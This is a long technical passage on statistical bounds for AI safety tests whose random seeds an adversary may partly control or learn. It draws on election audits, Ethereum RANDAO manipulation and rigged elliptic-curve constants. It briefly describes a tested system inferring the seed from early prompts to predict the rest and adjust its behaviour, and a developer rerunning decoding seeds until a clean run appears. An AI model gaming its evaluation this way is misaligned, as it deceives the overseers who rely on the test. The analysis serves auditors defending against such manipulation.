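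The two sides disagree mainly about what the public has to understand. Cordero and his colleagues want most citizens to understand why the process works. Calandrino and his colleagues drop this requirement, arguing that most people do not understand the statistics of an audit either and must rely on impartial experts for both. They concede that Cordero and his colleagues' analysis is careful if one assumes that officials will not or cannot use generators properly.

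Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, takes a position between the two. He recommends the dice method for simple draws in which every precinct has the same chance. If the chances differ, a state with 5,000 precincts would need 30,000 rolls, or more than 83 hours at ten seconds each. He therefore proposes rolling 15 digits in public and computing a number for each precinct from them, with a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. Boulder County's *Procedure* for its 2008 audit used this method to assign random numbers to 525 ballot batches. Rivest's statistical tests revealed no weakness in the formula, but he calls it a heuristic, and some other parameter settings gave worrying results.

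Choosing every prompt by dice is impractical for a safety test the size of the running example. Ten thousand six-digit prompt numbers take 60,000 rolls of a ten-sided die, while a 128-bit seed takes only 39. Officials still roll dice in public. Votebeat (2022) describes Pennsylvania state employees taking turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce one long number for that year's election audit.

### When a short seed has also lost bits

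The remaining case is a seed that an adversary can partly set or read, feeding a generator that is itself imperfect. As before, μ is the miss probability under honest draws. Let ε be the generator's distinguishing advantage, the largest amount by which the probability of a relevant event can differ between lists from a uniform seed and honest draws. With a uniform seed, the test then misses the dangerous set with probability at most μ + ε. Losing k bits of min-entropy can multiply this by at most 2^k, so

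P(miss) ≤ 2^k · (μ + ε).

The generator's error ε has to be added to the miss probability before accounting for the seed's loss of k bits, because a generator's security guarantee covers only uniform seeds. The loss therefore magnifies ε as well as the miss probability.

Dodis and Yu discuss a more general tool, the dense model theorem. It roughly states that, to anyone with limited computing power, the output from a weakened seed looks like a random string that has lost only as many bits of min-entropy as the seed. The theorem also increases ε by a factor of at least 2^k, and the versions they discuss hold only against adversaries with far less computing time than the generator can otherwise withstand. An auditor who cares about one event at a time can use the plain formula, which avoids this tighter limit on computing time.

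Suppose the auditor assumes k = 20 and wants a miss probability of at most 5 per cent. Then μ + ε must not exceed 0.05 / 2^20, or 4.8 × 10^-8. If the generator's error ε may take up one hundredth of this limit, it must be below 4.8 × 10^-10, about 2^-31. By the coverage formula, allowing for that error adds only about ten prompts to the 16,851 already required for a loss of 20 bits.

The next table takes ε from the square-root formula for a million candidate sets, assuming a generator that mixes well.

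| Seed | Bits (m) | ε | ε after a loss of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 | 0.010 | no limit |
| 32 bits | 32 | 4.0 × 10^-5 | no limit |
| 15 rolls of a ten-sided die | 49.8 | 8.3 × 10^-8 | 0.087 |
| 20 rolls of a ten-sided die | 66.4 | 2.6 × 10^-10 | 0.0003 |
| 128 bits | 128 | 1.4 × 10^-19 | 1.5 × 10^-13 |

Fifteen rolls, the number in Rivest's proposal, are more than enough if nobody has interfered with the seed. If interference removes 20 bits from a fifteen-roll seed, the allowance for the generator alone would exceed the 5 per cent limit. Twenty rolls, which Stark and Ottoboni recommend for general statistical work, are just enough after the same loss.

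Solving the formula for m gives a rule for the seed length. If the short seed may add at most t to the final miss probability, then

m ≥ 2 · ( k + log2(1/t) ) + log2( ln N ) − 1.

For k = 20, t = 0.0005 and a million candidate sets, the rule gives 65 bits. If the adversary may choose any 1,000 prompts in the pool, it gives 74 bits. An adversary who can also choose among several generators has more candidates, so the auditor should multiply N by the number of generators available. The rule is cautious because it requires two more seed bits per lost bit. Because μ must already be tiny, a sharper calculation requires only one more seed bit per lost bit, which lowers the 74 bits to 52.

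Using a longer seed takes almost no extra effort, so an auditor has little reason to choose a short one. Under the cautious rule, a 128-bit seed tolerates a loss of up to 47 bits and a 256-bit seed up to 111, even if the adversary may choose any 1,000 prompts. These figures depend on the generator mixing well. Nobody has proved that any practical generator does, and the evidence for the standard cryptographic ones is that many experts have tried and failed to break them.

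Another reason to use a long seed in a safety test is that the tested system receives its prompts one after another and may still be able to change its behaviour. The first two prompts of the running test carry about 40 bits of information. If the seed has only 32 bits, a system with access to a computer could try all 4.3 billion seeds, find the one that matches, and list the other 9,998 prompts. The coverage guarantee would then be void. With 128 bits, the same search is out of reach. In Rescorla's view, an election audit needs a seed that nobody can predict but does not need one too long to search, because the attacker has to choose the precincts before the seed exists.

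## How much wider should a reported failure rate be?

A safety test usually ends in a statement such as "the system fails on fewer than 0.03 per cent of prompts, with 95 per cent confidence". The confidence describes the draw: whatever the true failure rate is, at most 5 tests in 100 will produce a bound that lies below it. This 5 per cent is the error level α. An adversary who controls part of the seed can make such misleading draws more common. The auditor can compensate by calculating the bound at a stricter error level, α/2^k. After a loss of ten bits, a clean test of 10,000 prompts then supports a bound of 0.099 per cent instead of 0.030. (Formulas and figures without a source are derivations, not published findings.)

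### Dividing the error level

Once the auditor has fixed the system, the pool, the generator and the formula for the bound, each seed leads to one count of failures and so to one bound. "The bound lies below the true rate" is therefore a set of seeds, an event like any other. If the auditor calculates the bound at error level α/2^k, this event has nominal probability at most α/2^k, and a loss of k bits raises it to at most

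2^k · (α/2^k) = α.

The auditor can compute the bound at error level α/2^k without knowing the true rate, because the nominal guarantee holds for every rate. The bound remains valid if the adversary reads k leaked bits before deciding where the system will fail. The true rate may then depend on the leaked value, but for each of the 2^k possible values, the bound is too low with nominal probability at most α/2^k. By the union bound, the total probability of error is at most α.

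In the running example, the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. An ordinary 95 per cent upper bound falls below that rate whenever the test finds four failures or fewer, which happens in 2.9 per cent of honest tests. An adversary who picks the best of 1,024 tests is practically certain to find such a test. At the stricter error level of 0.05/1,024, the bound is too low only if the test finds no failures. The same adversary can find a test with no failures 4.5 per cent of the time, which is within the permitted 5 per cent.

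The factor 2^k limits how much more often misleading tests occur, not how far a test can mislead, so multiplying the failure rate itself by 2^k is a mistake. Doing so would turn the bound of 0.030 per cent into 31 per cent after ten lost bits, and a bound based on five failures into more than 100 per cent. A system that fails on 31 per cent of prompts would pass a test of 10,000 with a probability of about 10^-1,600, which remains negligible when multiplied by a thousand.

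Statisticians already use this correction for analysts who look at the data before choosing what to test. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, work with p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test were true. They prove that an analyst whose choice has β-approximate max-information k with the data keeps the rate of false discoveries at α by rejecting a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most

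(α − β) / 2^k.

*Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the same formula to data that an algorithm collects step by step. Esposito and colleagues replace k with maximal leakage. They compare this with the simplest remedy, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests the analyst could have chosen. Maximal leakage never exceeds the logarithm of that number, so their correction is never stricter than the simple one.

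The β in the formula can account for the buggy program, which uses a known default seed in one run out of 128. With β = 1/128 and no other loss, the auditor works at an error level of 4.2 per cent, and a clean test supports a bound of 0.032 per cent instead of 0.030 per cent. If the seed has also lost ten bits, the bound is 0.101 per cent. The bug has little effect here because a 95 per cent bound already allows for one wrong result in 20.

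If β reaches α, the formula leaves no error level to work with. *Honest confidence sets under experiment-level failure* (2026) considers experiments that may fail outright with a probability as high as α. It proposes calculating an interval at a stricter error level and sometimes, at random, reporting the entire possible range instead. This preserves the guarantee. But with 10,000 observations, α at 5 per cent and a stricter level of 1 per cent, about one audit in six would report the entire range, and few people would pay for an audit with that risk.

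An auditor with a short seed should also subtract the generator's error ε, which gives α/2^k − ε. With a 128-bit seed and a generator that mixes well, the subtraction makes no visible difference.

### Bounds for counts and for scores

Suppose the test finds no failures. The upper bound is the rate p at which 2^k · (1 − p)^n equals α:

p = 1 − (α/2^k)^(1/n) ≈ ( ln(1/α) + k · ln 2 ) / n.

This is the coverage formula solved for p instead of n. With k = 0 it is a familiar tool in medicine, where *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small trials without adverse events. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the Rule of Three, in the form 3/n, to surgeons who read about operations with no recorded complications. For a seed that has lost k bits, 3/n becomes

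(3 + 0.69k) / n.

For a test that finds x failures, the exact bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the rate p at which an honest test would find x or fewer failures with probability exactly α/2^k. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies the reliability of systems built from several AI agents, proves the matching lower limit for success rates without approximation, for tests of any length. The limit is somewhat cautious because failures come in whole numbers, which usually keeps the true error probability below the permitted one.

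| Failures in 10,000 prompts | Measured rate | Upper bound, k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% | 0.099% | 0.168% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 0.205% | 0.291% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.63% | 0.84% | 0.98% |

The short formula gives 0.169 per cent for the last entry in the top row. Losing ten bits of min-entropy more than triples the bound for a test with no failures, but raises the bound for a test with 50 failures by only a third. The correction therefore matters most for systems that appear to have no failures.

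Many evaluations use a quicker method, adding a multiple of the standard error to the measured rate. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this because language-model tests rarely supply many independent samples. Lost bits make the problem worse because the auditor has to use the curve much further into its tail, where it fits small counts badly. For five failures in 10,000, the quick method gives a bound of 0.087 per cent instead of 0.105 with an honest seed, and 0.137 instead of 0.205 after a loss of ten bits. With no failures, it gives a bound of zero for any k.

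Some tests grade each answer on a scale, for instance from 0 for harmless to 1 for extremely harmful, and report the average. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these scores as it did to short seeds, with n prompts in place of the 2^m seeds. (Dwork and colleagues use a more general form, McDiarmid's inequality.) Allowing for errors in both directions and for k lost bits gives Hoeffding's half-width with one extra term:

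t = √( ( ln(2/α) + k · ln 2 ) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 prompts at 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is 1.36 percentage points if the seed is uniformly random, 2.30 points if it has lost ten bits of min-entropy, and 2.96 points if it has lost twenty.

An auditor counting rare failures should use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound rather than Hoeffding's. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding which questions a model may answer, offers both bounds on its failure rate. For a test of 10,000 prompts with no failures, the one-sided Hoeffding bound is 1.22 per cent, about 40 times the exact one. Switching from Hoeffding to Clopper–Pearson lowers the bound by more than losing ten bits of min-entropy raises it.

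A report that makes several claims must also divide the error level among them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), on agents that modify themselves and test the result on reused benchmarks, combines two Clopper–Pearson limits and gives each a quarter of the permitted error. An auditor who tracks 20 kinds of failure and wants 95 per cent confidence in all 20 bounds together would compute each bound at error level α/(20 · 2^k). After a loss of ten bits, dividing by 20 raises the bound for a kind of failure that never appeared from 0.099 to 0.129 per cent.

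### Why the margin grows slowly

A factor of 1,024 in probability costs so little because very misleading samples are extremely rare. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study how far an estimate drifts from the truth when someone picks it from many for its value. For the largest of m independent estimates that follow a normal curve with standard error σ, the average drift is at most σ · √(2 ln m), and it approaches this limit as m grows. An adversary who picks the best of 2^k seeds can therefore shift a measured average by at most about

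√(2k · ln 2) standard errors.

This comes to 1.2 standard errors for one bit, 3.7 for ten and 5.3 for twenty. The actual average shifts are 0.6, 3.2 and 4.9. The general square-root bound of Dodis and Yu allows a shift of 32 standard errors after ten bits, because it covers quantities that stray from their average far more often than a sample mean does.

The same term appears inside Hoeffding's half-width, which can also be written as

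t = ( 1/(2√n) ) · √( 2 ln(2/α) + 2k · ln 2 ).

Here 1/(2√n) is the largest possible standard error of the mean of n independent scores between 0 and 1. The term 2 ln(2/α) accounts for random sampling error, and 2k · ln 2 accounts for the adversary's influence over the seed.

If a system fails on 1 per cent of prompts, an honest test of 10,000 prompts finds 100 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest count among 1,024 such tests is about 70. The ordinary 95 per cent upper bound for 70 failures is 0.85 per cent, which is below the true rate. The corrected bound is about 1.1 per cent.

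Russo and Zou also prove a version that holds for any way of choosing an estimate, with mutual information, measured in nats, replacing ln m. Mutual information is a poor guide to rare errors, but it limits the average drift, so an auditor who cares only about average drift can use it.

### Reporting the largest loss a claim survives

Readers of an audit will disagree about how many bits an adversary could have controlled. The auditor can let each of them apply their own figure by stating the largest k at which a claim still holds. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below p₀, and the test found x failures. Let P be the probability that an honest test would find x failures or fewer if the rate were exactly p₀. The claim holds at error level α as long as 2^k · P is at most α, so the largest tolerable loss is

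k_max = log2(α / P).

For zero failures in 10,000 and a claim of "below 0.1 per cent", P is 4.5 × 10^-5 and k_max is 10.1 bits. This means the claim holds unless someone could have picked the best of more than about 1,100 complete tests. Most readers will probably find a number of tests easier to judge than a number of bits.

| Failures in 10,000 prompts | Largest loss for "below 0.1%" | Largest loss for "below 0.2%" |
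|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 bits | 24.6 bits |
| 1 | 6.7 bits | 20.2 bits |
| 2 | 4.2 bits | 16.8 bits |
| 3 | 2.3 bits | 14.0 bits |
| 4 | 0.8 bits | 11.5 bits |
| 5 | claim fails | 9.5 bits |

With an ordinary 95 per cent bound, a test with no failures and a test with four both support a failure rate "below 0.1 per cent". But the table shows that the test with four failures would no longer support that claim if someone could choose between just two seeds.

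This way of reporting follows from the formulas, but it is a proposal, not an established standard. Readers must choose k based on how the seed was produced, without looking at the result. Someone who first sees that the claim holds up to 10.1 bits, and then decides that the adversary had at most ten, has no guarantee. But readers can choose the threshold p₀ after seeing the result, because if an upper bound is valid, so is every threshold above it.

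### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it by the likelihood of the result. For a clean test with an honest seed, the likelihood is (1 − p)^n. After a loss of k bits it can be as high as

min( 1, 2^k · (1 − p)^n ),

and a cautious auditor uses this capped value for every rate above zero. The cap is nearly accurate for an adversary who picks the cleanest of 2^k tests, since the true likelihood is then at least 63 per cent of it.

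Suppose an auditor considers it equally likely that the system never fails and that it fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts. If the seed is fully random, a test of 10,000 prompts with no failures lowers the probability of the 0.1 per cent failure rate from 50 per cent to 0.0045 per cent. If the seed has lost ten bits of min-entropy, the same result lowers it only to 4.4 per cent. If the seed has lost 14.4 bits, the result is no evidence that the system never fails.

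Doubt about k limits how much evidence any test can provide. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer picked the whole seed, a dangerous system passes at least 10 per cent of the time, however many prompts the auditor draws. A clean result can then favour "safe" over "dangerous" by at most a factor of ten.

The capped likelihood is flat up to a failure rate of k · ln 2 / n and then falls quickly. If the auditor starts with a prior in which all failure rates are equally likely, then after a clean test of 10,000 prompts they can be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 0.030 per cent with an honest seed, 0.079 per cent after a loss of ten bits and 0.142 per cent after twenty. The last two figures are lower than the corrected bounds above because the auditor's belief is spread over the whole flat stretch, including rates close to zero.

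The result depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for someone without prior knowledge, gives 0.019 per cent for an honest seed and 0.072 per cent after ten lost bits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommend a prior based on what the analyst knows.

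### Is the correction too strict?

The same work warns that cautious 95 per cent bounds can mislead people who use them in later calculations. A company that expects a million conversations might multiply that number by the corrected bound of 0.099 per cent and plan for 990 failures. With the flat prior and the capped likelihood, the average failure rate is 0.040 per cent, or about 400 failures. The bound is useful for judging whether a claim of safety is justified, but a planner who wants an expected number should use the average.

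A stricter bound also makes good systems more likely to fail the test. Suppose a system fails on 0.02 per cent of prompts and must show a rate below 0.1 per cent. With a fully random seed and 10,000 prompts, it passes if the test finds at most four failures, which happens 95 per cent of the time. If the auditor allows for ten lost bits, it passes only if the test finds no failures, and the chance of that is 14 per cent. Drawing about 30,000 prompts raises the chance of passing to 96 per cent. An auditor who plans for the correction can therefore offset it by drawing more prompts, but adding it after a 10,000-prompt test would make most systems like this one fail.

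A sharper formula would not avoid this widening against an adversary who chooses among independent seeds. For a clean test after ten lost bits, the exact correction for that case gives 0.0990 per cent, and the general one gives 0.0992. The auditor would gain more by showing that the adversary fixed the bits before the rest of the seed existed, because with a good generator those bits change almost nothing.

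### Grader errors and unrealistic prompts

The opposite complaint is that the correction deals with a small problem and ignores larger ones. For rare failures there is a lot to this. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider tests in which a language model grades the answers. The grader flags a share TPR of the bad answers and, by mistake, a share FPR of the good ones. A system with failure rate p then appears to have the rate

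FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p.

Feng and colleagues estimate both shares from a small set of human-labelled answers and widen the margin to allow for errors in these estimates. They test claims such as "below 25 per cent", for which a hundred labels can be enough.

For a claim of "below 0.1 per cent", grader errors matter far more than lost bits of min-entropy. Losing ten bits adds 0.07 percentage points to the bound for a clean test. Suppose the grader catches 90 per cent of bad answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. It then flags 1.089 per cent of answers from a system that fails 0.1 per cent of the time and 1 per cent from a system that never fails, a difference of 0.089 points. If people have labelled 100 good answers, the estimate of the false positive rate alone has a standard error of about one point. Reducing that to 0.03 points would take about 110,000 labels.

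The practical solution is to have people check every flagged answer, which removes the false alarms. The auditor then only has to correct for missed failures, by dividing the bound by the share of failures the grader catches. If the grader catches 80 per cent, the bound for a clean test with ten bits of min-entropy lost rises from 0.099 to 0.124 per cent.

Correcting α doesn't make the prompts more realistic, and unrealistic prompts did more damage in OpenAI's deployment simulation than lost bits would have. Eshra and colleagues describe a similar limitation of automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a system fail. It finds severe failures, but the number it finds doesn't measure how likely failures are under any independently chosen distribution of prompts. An auditor who includes such prompts in the count has no nominal probability to which α/2^k could apply.

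The correction is still worth making despite these problems, because they need different repairs. An auditor can measure a grader's mistakes with more labels and compare simulated with real traffic after release, but neither check would reveal that someone had picked the sample.

### Bounds reported for language models in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on language models reports estimates of rare failures without a proven error level. Angell and colleagues, for example, suggest that their estimates could guide deployment decisions. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that such estimates lack theoretical guarantees of accuracy. The objection matters here too, because the auditor needs an error level to divide by 2^k.

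Papers that prove bounds generally assume independent draws. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which limits how often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated, is unusually explicit about this assumption. Its bound for a clean audit requires the auditor to fix the number of documents in advance, and it can fail if documents share an author. An auditor who decides when to stop after seeing results needs a different procedure. If the auditor may stop at any of ten points fixed in advance, the effect on the union bound is the same as that of choosing among ten seeds, a loss of 3.3 bits of min-entropy.

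Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The relevant seed is the one that drives the model's random choice of words. In their experiments with Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, each method was limited to 1,000 tokens, and ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The 95 per cent upper bounds ranged from 3.8 to 28.4 per cent. By their formula, the lowest bound corresponds to about 95 complete answers and the highest to about 11.

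With so few answers, losing bits of min-entropy can raise the upper bound on the failure rate substantially. For a typical Phi-4 result, based on about 12 answers, a loss of ten bits would raise the bound from 26 to 59 per cent. For the longest Llama runs, the same loss would raise it from 3.8 to 10.6 per cent. The graders are also simple, and in three of the four experiments they count an answer as harmful if it contains a term from a short list, such as "nitric acid".

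The paper's main contribution is a lower bound that does not depend on a random sample. A program explores the tree of possible answers, starting with branches that look likely to become harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities the model assigns to the harmful answers it finds. The sum cannot exceed the true probability, even if the search misses most of the harmful answers. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, these lower bounds reached about one in a million for a question about robbing a bank.

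Such a lower bound remains true however many seed bits are lost, though an adversary who misdirects the search could keep it close to zero. An auditor can use it to prove that a model sometimes gives harmful answers, but needs an upper bound to show that those answers are rare. For the upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues also use Clopper–Pearson limits on independent samples.

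## How many bits should an auditor assume the adversary has?

Every correction so far takes k as given. The auditor cannot read k off the seed or the test result, and has to work it out from the procedure. That means counting the choices someone could have made with an eye to the result, and the messages about the seed someone could have received. The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to overlook some of the choices, and for some kinds of interference bits are the wrong unit. (As before, figures without a source are worked arithmetic.)

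### What one seed can show

An audit produces one seed, which is consistent with every k from 0 (a uniform seed) to 128 (a seed that never varies). Repeating the audit hardly helps. If an adversary has confined the seed to a hidden set of 2^108 values, k is 20, and the auditor would have to collect about 2^54 seeds, or 18 million billion, before expecting to see a repeat.

The auditor can't infer the number of bits from the test result either, because a clean result may come from a safe system or from a dangerous one whose developer picked the cleanest of 1,024 samples.

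NIST's SP 800-90B describes ways to estimate min-entropy from a long record of a source's output. These methods suit a noisy circuit whose flaws stay much the same from one sample to the next, but they do not model a person who knows or selects the output. A developer who keeps the best of 1,024 outputs from a good generator would pass such tests, because the selected seeds look just like the rejected ones to anyone who doesn't know the dangerous set.

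### Counting the options

The auditor can go through the procedure from the first line of the generator to the published result, checking at each step whether anyone with an interest in the result could have decided differently, knowing what the decision would do to the test. If they had N options, the step gives the adversary log2(N) bits. A leak also gives the adversary log2(N) bits if someone who can still change the system's behaviour could have received any of N messages about the seed.

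| Choice or leak | Options | Bits | Upper limit for an event of nominal probability 0.0045% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of eight equally likely topics the test covers (leak) | 8 | 3.0 | 0.036% |
| Twenty complete runs, of which the developer reports one | 20 | 4.3 | 0.090% |
| Any test date within a year | 365 | 8.5 | 1.6% |
| Topic, runs and date together | 58,400 | 15.8 | 100% |
| A freely chosen 32-bit seed | 4.3 billion | 32 | 100% |

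The topic leak can give the developer an advantage of the full three bits. Suppose the developer has time to repair the system on only one of the eight topics. Knowing the tested topic raises the developer's chance of picking it from one in eight to certainty.

The twenty runs add to the adversary's bits only if each has a fresh seed or the system's answers vary from run to run. Choosing the date adds bits only when the developer can see how a date affects the test before committing to it. If the day's lottery numbers supply the seed, a developer who must name the day in advance gains nothing, but one who can wait for a good draw and then declare that day the test date has 365 tries.

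The numbers of options at separate steps multiply, so their bits add up. If the developer can choose the topic, the runs and the date, an auditor needs 13,964 prompts instead of 2,995 to catch a dangerous set of base rate 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. But the bits add up only if each combination of options leads to a different test. A developer who can already write any 32-bit seed into the program gains nothing more from choosing the date, because the generator can still produce only 4.3 billion lists.

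Choices that the auditor made honestly and blindly do no harm, but an outsider can't tell them from choices that somebody tried out first. Running a generator takes a fraction of a second and leaves no trace, so it seems right to count all of an undocumented choice's bits as the adversary's.

### Ethereum's shared random number

The best-documented case of bits that someone can set last comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that needs a new random number every 6.4 minutes. The number determines which participants, called validators, may add blocks of transactions and collect the rewards. Validators deposit money as a stake, and their chance of selection is proportional to it. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) describe the mechanism. Each 6.4-minute period, called an epoch, has 32 slots, and each slot is assigned to one validator, the proposer. Ethereum keeps a running random value called RANDAO. When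 proposers publish a block, they sign the epoch number with their private key, and the software XORs a hash of the signature into RANDAO, flipping its bits wherever the hash has a one. The value of RANDAO at the end of an epoch determines the proposers two epochs later.

A proposer's key and the epoch number determine the signature, and anyone can check it, so the proposer can only choose whether to publish the block or withhold it. Withholding the block leaves the running value unchanged.

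Now let one owner hold the last two slots of an epoch. Write R for the running value just before them, and a and b for the hashes of the owner's two signatures. The owner can compute both hashes in advance and choose among four final values:

- R, by withholding both blocks
- R ⊕ a, by publishing only the first
- R ⊕ b, by publishing only the second
- R ⊕ a ⊕ b, by publishing both.

Someone who owns the last t slots can choose among 2^t outcomes, which gives them t bits of control. An earlier slot gives no control if someone else's slot follows it, because the owner cannot predict that person's signature. In *RANDAO-based RNG*, Do, Tran and Le (2024) call this use of the final slots the last revealer attack. An auditor who takes a seed from RANDAO is exposed to the same attack.

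An owner with a share α of the total stake holds exactly the last t slots with probability (1 − α) · α^t. Averaging 2^t over these probabilities gives the average number of outcomes open to the owner,

(1 − α) / (1 − 2α), for α below one half.

An adversary with 20 per cent of the stake multiplies the miss probability by at most 1.33 on average, so in the running example that probability rises from 0.0045 per cent to at most 0.0060 per cent.

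The published gains are also small. Alpturer and Weinberg computed the strategy that wins an owner the most slots in the long run. An owner with 5 per cent of the stake can get 5.05 per cent of the slots, one with 10 per cent can get 10.19, and one with 20 per cent can get 20.68. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) reproduces these figures with a different method and then varies the rewards. MEV is the extra profit proposers can make by choosing and ordering the transactions in a block. With equal pay for every block, an owner with 30 per cent of the stake earns about 5 per cent more than by behaving honestly. If a run of five or more consecutive blocks brings a bonus worth ten blocks, the gain is about 10 per cent. The paper describes this reward scheme as an illustration, not an estimate of real profits.

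An auditor should not be much reassured by these numbers. They are long-run averages for an event that is common anyway, and the owner loses a reward for every block withheld. But an audit draws its seed only once, at an announced time, and the event that matters is rare.

Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, study a situation closer to an audit, in which the adversary wants one particular future slot. The attack begins several epochs earlier. In each epoch, the adversary uses the available choices partly to win the final slots of a later one, and sometimes also pushes other people's blocks out of the chain. In a post about the work, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, they report that an adversary with 28 per cent of the stake, the largest pool's share at the time, obtains the chosen slot with probability 65 per cent. With 33 per cent, the probability is 99.5 per cent.

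During the attack, the owner with 28 per cent of the stake can choose among 24 outcomes on average, or about five bits in the post's rounding. The formula above gives only 1.6 outcomes because it leaves out preparation. An auditor who counted only the choices open in the final epoch would therefore understate the adversary's options about fifteenfold. With 24 outcomes, the miss probability in the running example is at most 0.11 per cent.

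Alpturer and Weinberg looked for signs of this manipulation in about 125,000 epochs and found no significant rise in missed blocks near the ends of epochs, where withholding would show. Tapolcai and colleagues argue that their attack would be hard to notice, since on average the adversary sacrifices only 1.1 of its own slots and displaces half a block proposed by others. But k measures what an adversary could do, and restraint under ordinary block rewards is weak evidence of restraint when an epoch's random number decides whether a valuable AI system passes its audit.

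Counting only the adversary's own stake may also miss bits that it could buy from others. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents an Ethereum program that lets the holder of the last t slots auction the choice among the 2^t outcomes. The holder reveals the t contributions, bidders state which blocks they want published or withheld, and the program pays the holder once the chain shows the winning pattern. A second program bribes validators who put profit first to vote a block out of the chain, for less than 0.09 ether (about 334 dollars). A developer with no stake could therefore buy bits, so the auditor should count the final slots of everyone who might sell.

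### Freedom hidden in a "verifiable" procedure

Ethereum's choices are at least visible in its rules. Cryptographers have found hidden choices in procedures that seemed to leave none. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on elliptic curves, and each curve depends on a few published constants. If someone writing a standard secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, they could try a million sets of constants and publish a weak one. To rule this out, several standards recommend constants computed by hashing a public seed, and many of them call the resulting curves "verifiably random".

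The BADA55 Research Team points out that anyone who checks such a curve verifies only the hash computation. The curve would pass even if its author had chosen the seed with no randomness. To illustrate the freedom this leaves the author, the team generated about 250 curves of this kind.

A stricter rule requires seeds that look natural, such as digits of a famous constant. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) shows that whoever writes a standard still has many natural-looking options. Under a plausible model of what the public accepted for Brainpool, a family of standard curves from 2005, an attacker could target a weakness that affects one curve in a million. For a later proposal by Microsoft, the figure is one in a hundred thousand. In the terms used here, these procedures left the designers about 20 and 17 bits of choice, although the public saw only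 one set of constants and a reason for it in each case.

People may also not check at all. According to the BADA55 Research Team, the stated Brainpool procedure did not generate any of the standard Brainpool curves below 512 bits, and apparently nobody had tried to reproduce them.

The same freedom can arise in a safety test whose seed is "the hash of pi". The developer might have considered 12 respectable constants, 4 standard hash functions, 5 ways of writing a constant as bytes and 8 sensible orders for the prompts in the pool. That makes 1,920 combinations, or 10.9 bits, and a developer who tried them all would have an 8.3 per cent chance of finding a test that misses the dangerous set. The auditor therefore has to count all the procedures that readers would have accepted. Nobody can do this exactly, and two careful people's counts may well differ by several bits.

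### Language models as a source of randomness

A test program might ask a language model to pick a topic, shuffle a list or even write the seed. The model's reply depends only on its weights, the prompt and the random numbers that the sampling program uses to pick each word, so the model adds no randomness of its own. If the program always takes the most likely word, the reply has zero min-entropy for anyone who can run the model. If the program starts from a 32-bit seed, the reply has at most 32 bits of min-entropy, however long it is.

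If the model picking the seed favours one answer, the min-entropy is lower still. Suppose a model is asked for a random number from 1 to 100 and outputs 42 a quarter of the time. Its choice has at most 2 bits of min-entropy, compared with 6.6 for a uniform choice. If the number selects one of 100 lists of prompts, a developer who knows about this bias can make the system behave well on list 42, and it will pass at least a quarter of the time instead of once in a hundred.

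Longer outputs are safer, but not by as much as their length suggests. Suppose a model writes a 128-bit seed as 32 hexadecimal digits, and at every step the most likely digit has probability 0.2, given the digits before it. The string of most likely digits then has probability 0.2^32, so the seed has at most 74.3 bits of min-entropy, at least 53.7 fewer than a uniform seed. With a good generator, 74 bits would still be plenty against someone who knows the model's output probabilities but cannot choose the seed. A stock string is more dangerous. If the model writes "0123456789abcdef" twice in one run out of a hundred, the min-entropy is at most 6.6 bits, and the seed has the same flaw as the program with the default value.

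An auditor with access to the weights can compute the exact probability of any given string. Each probability gives an upper bound on the min-entropy, because the most likely string is at least as likely as the one the auditor checked. Finding the most likely string is much harder, so this method can show that a source has too little min-entropy but not that it has enough.

The decoding seed, which sets the random choices in the tested system's answers, needs the same care. Angell and colleagues found that a model may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply, so this seed can determine whether a prompt counts as a failure.

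Suppose a system answers ten of a test's prompts badly half the time and never answers the others badly. An honest run has no bad answers with probability 2^-10, or about 0.1 per cent. A developer who repeats the whole test with 1,024 decoding seeds gets at least one clean run 63 per cent of the time. If the developer instead repeats only the failed prompts, with up to five tries per prompt, the result is clean 73 per cent of the time and takes only about nine extra answers on average. An auditor who records the prompts but not the number of attempts would see nothing unusual in either case.

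### When bits overstate the damage

Counting bits can also be far too strict. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 prompts leak before the test. That is a leak of nearly 2,000 bits, so the general bound gives no guarantee. But the auditor can leave these prompts out of the count, as with prompts that the developer chose. If the auditor drew all the prompts independently, the leaked ones give no information about the other 9,900, so the full guarantee holds for those. Leaving out the leaked prompts raises the miss probability from one in 22,000 to one in 20,000.

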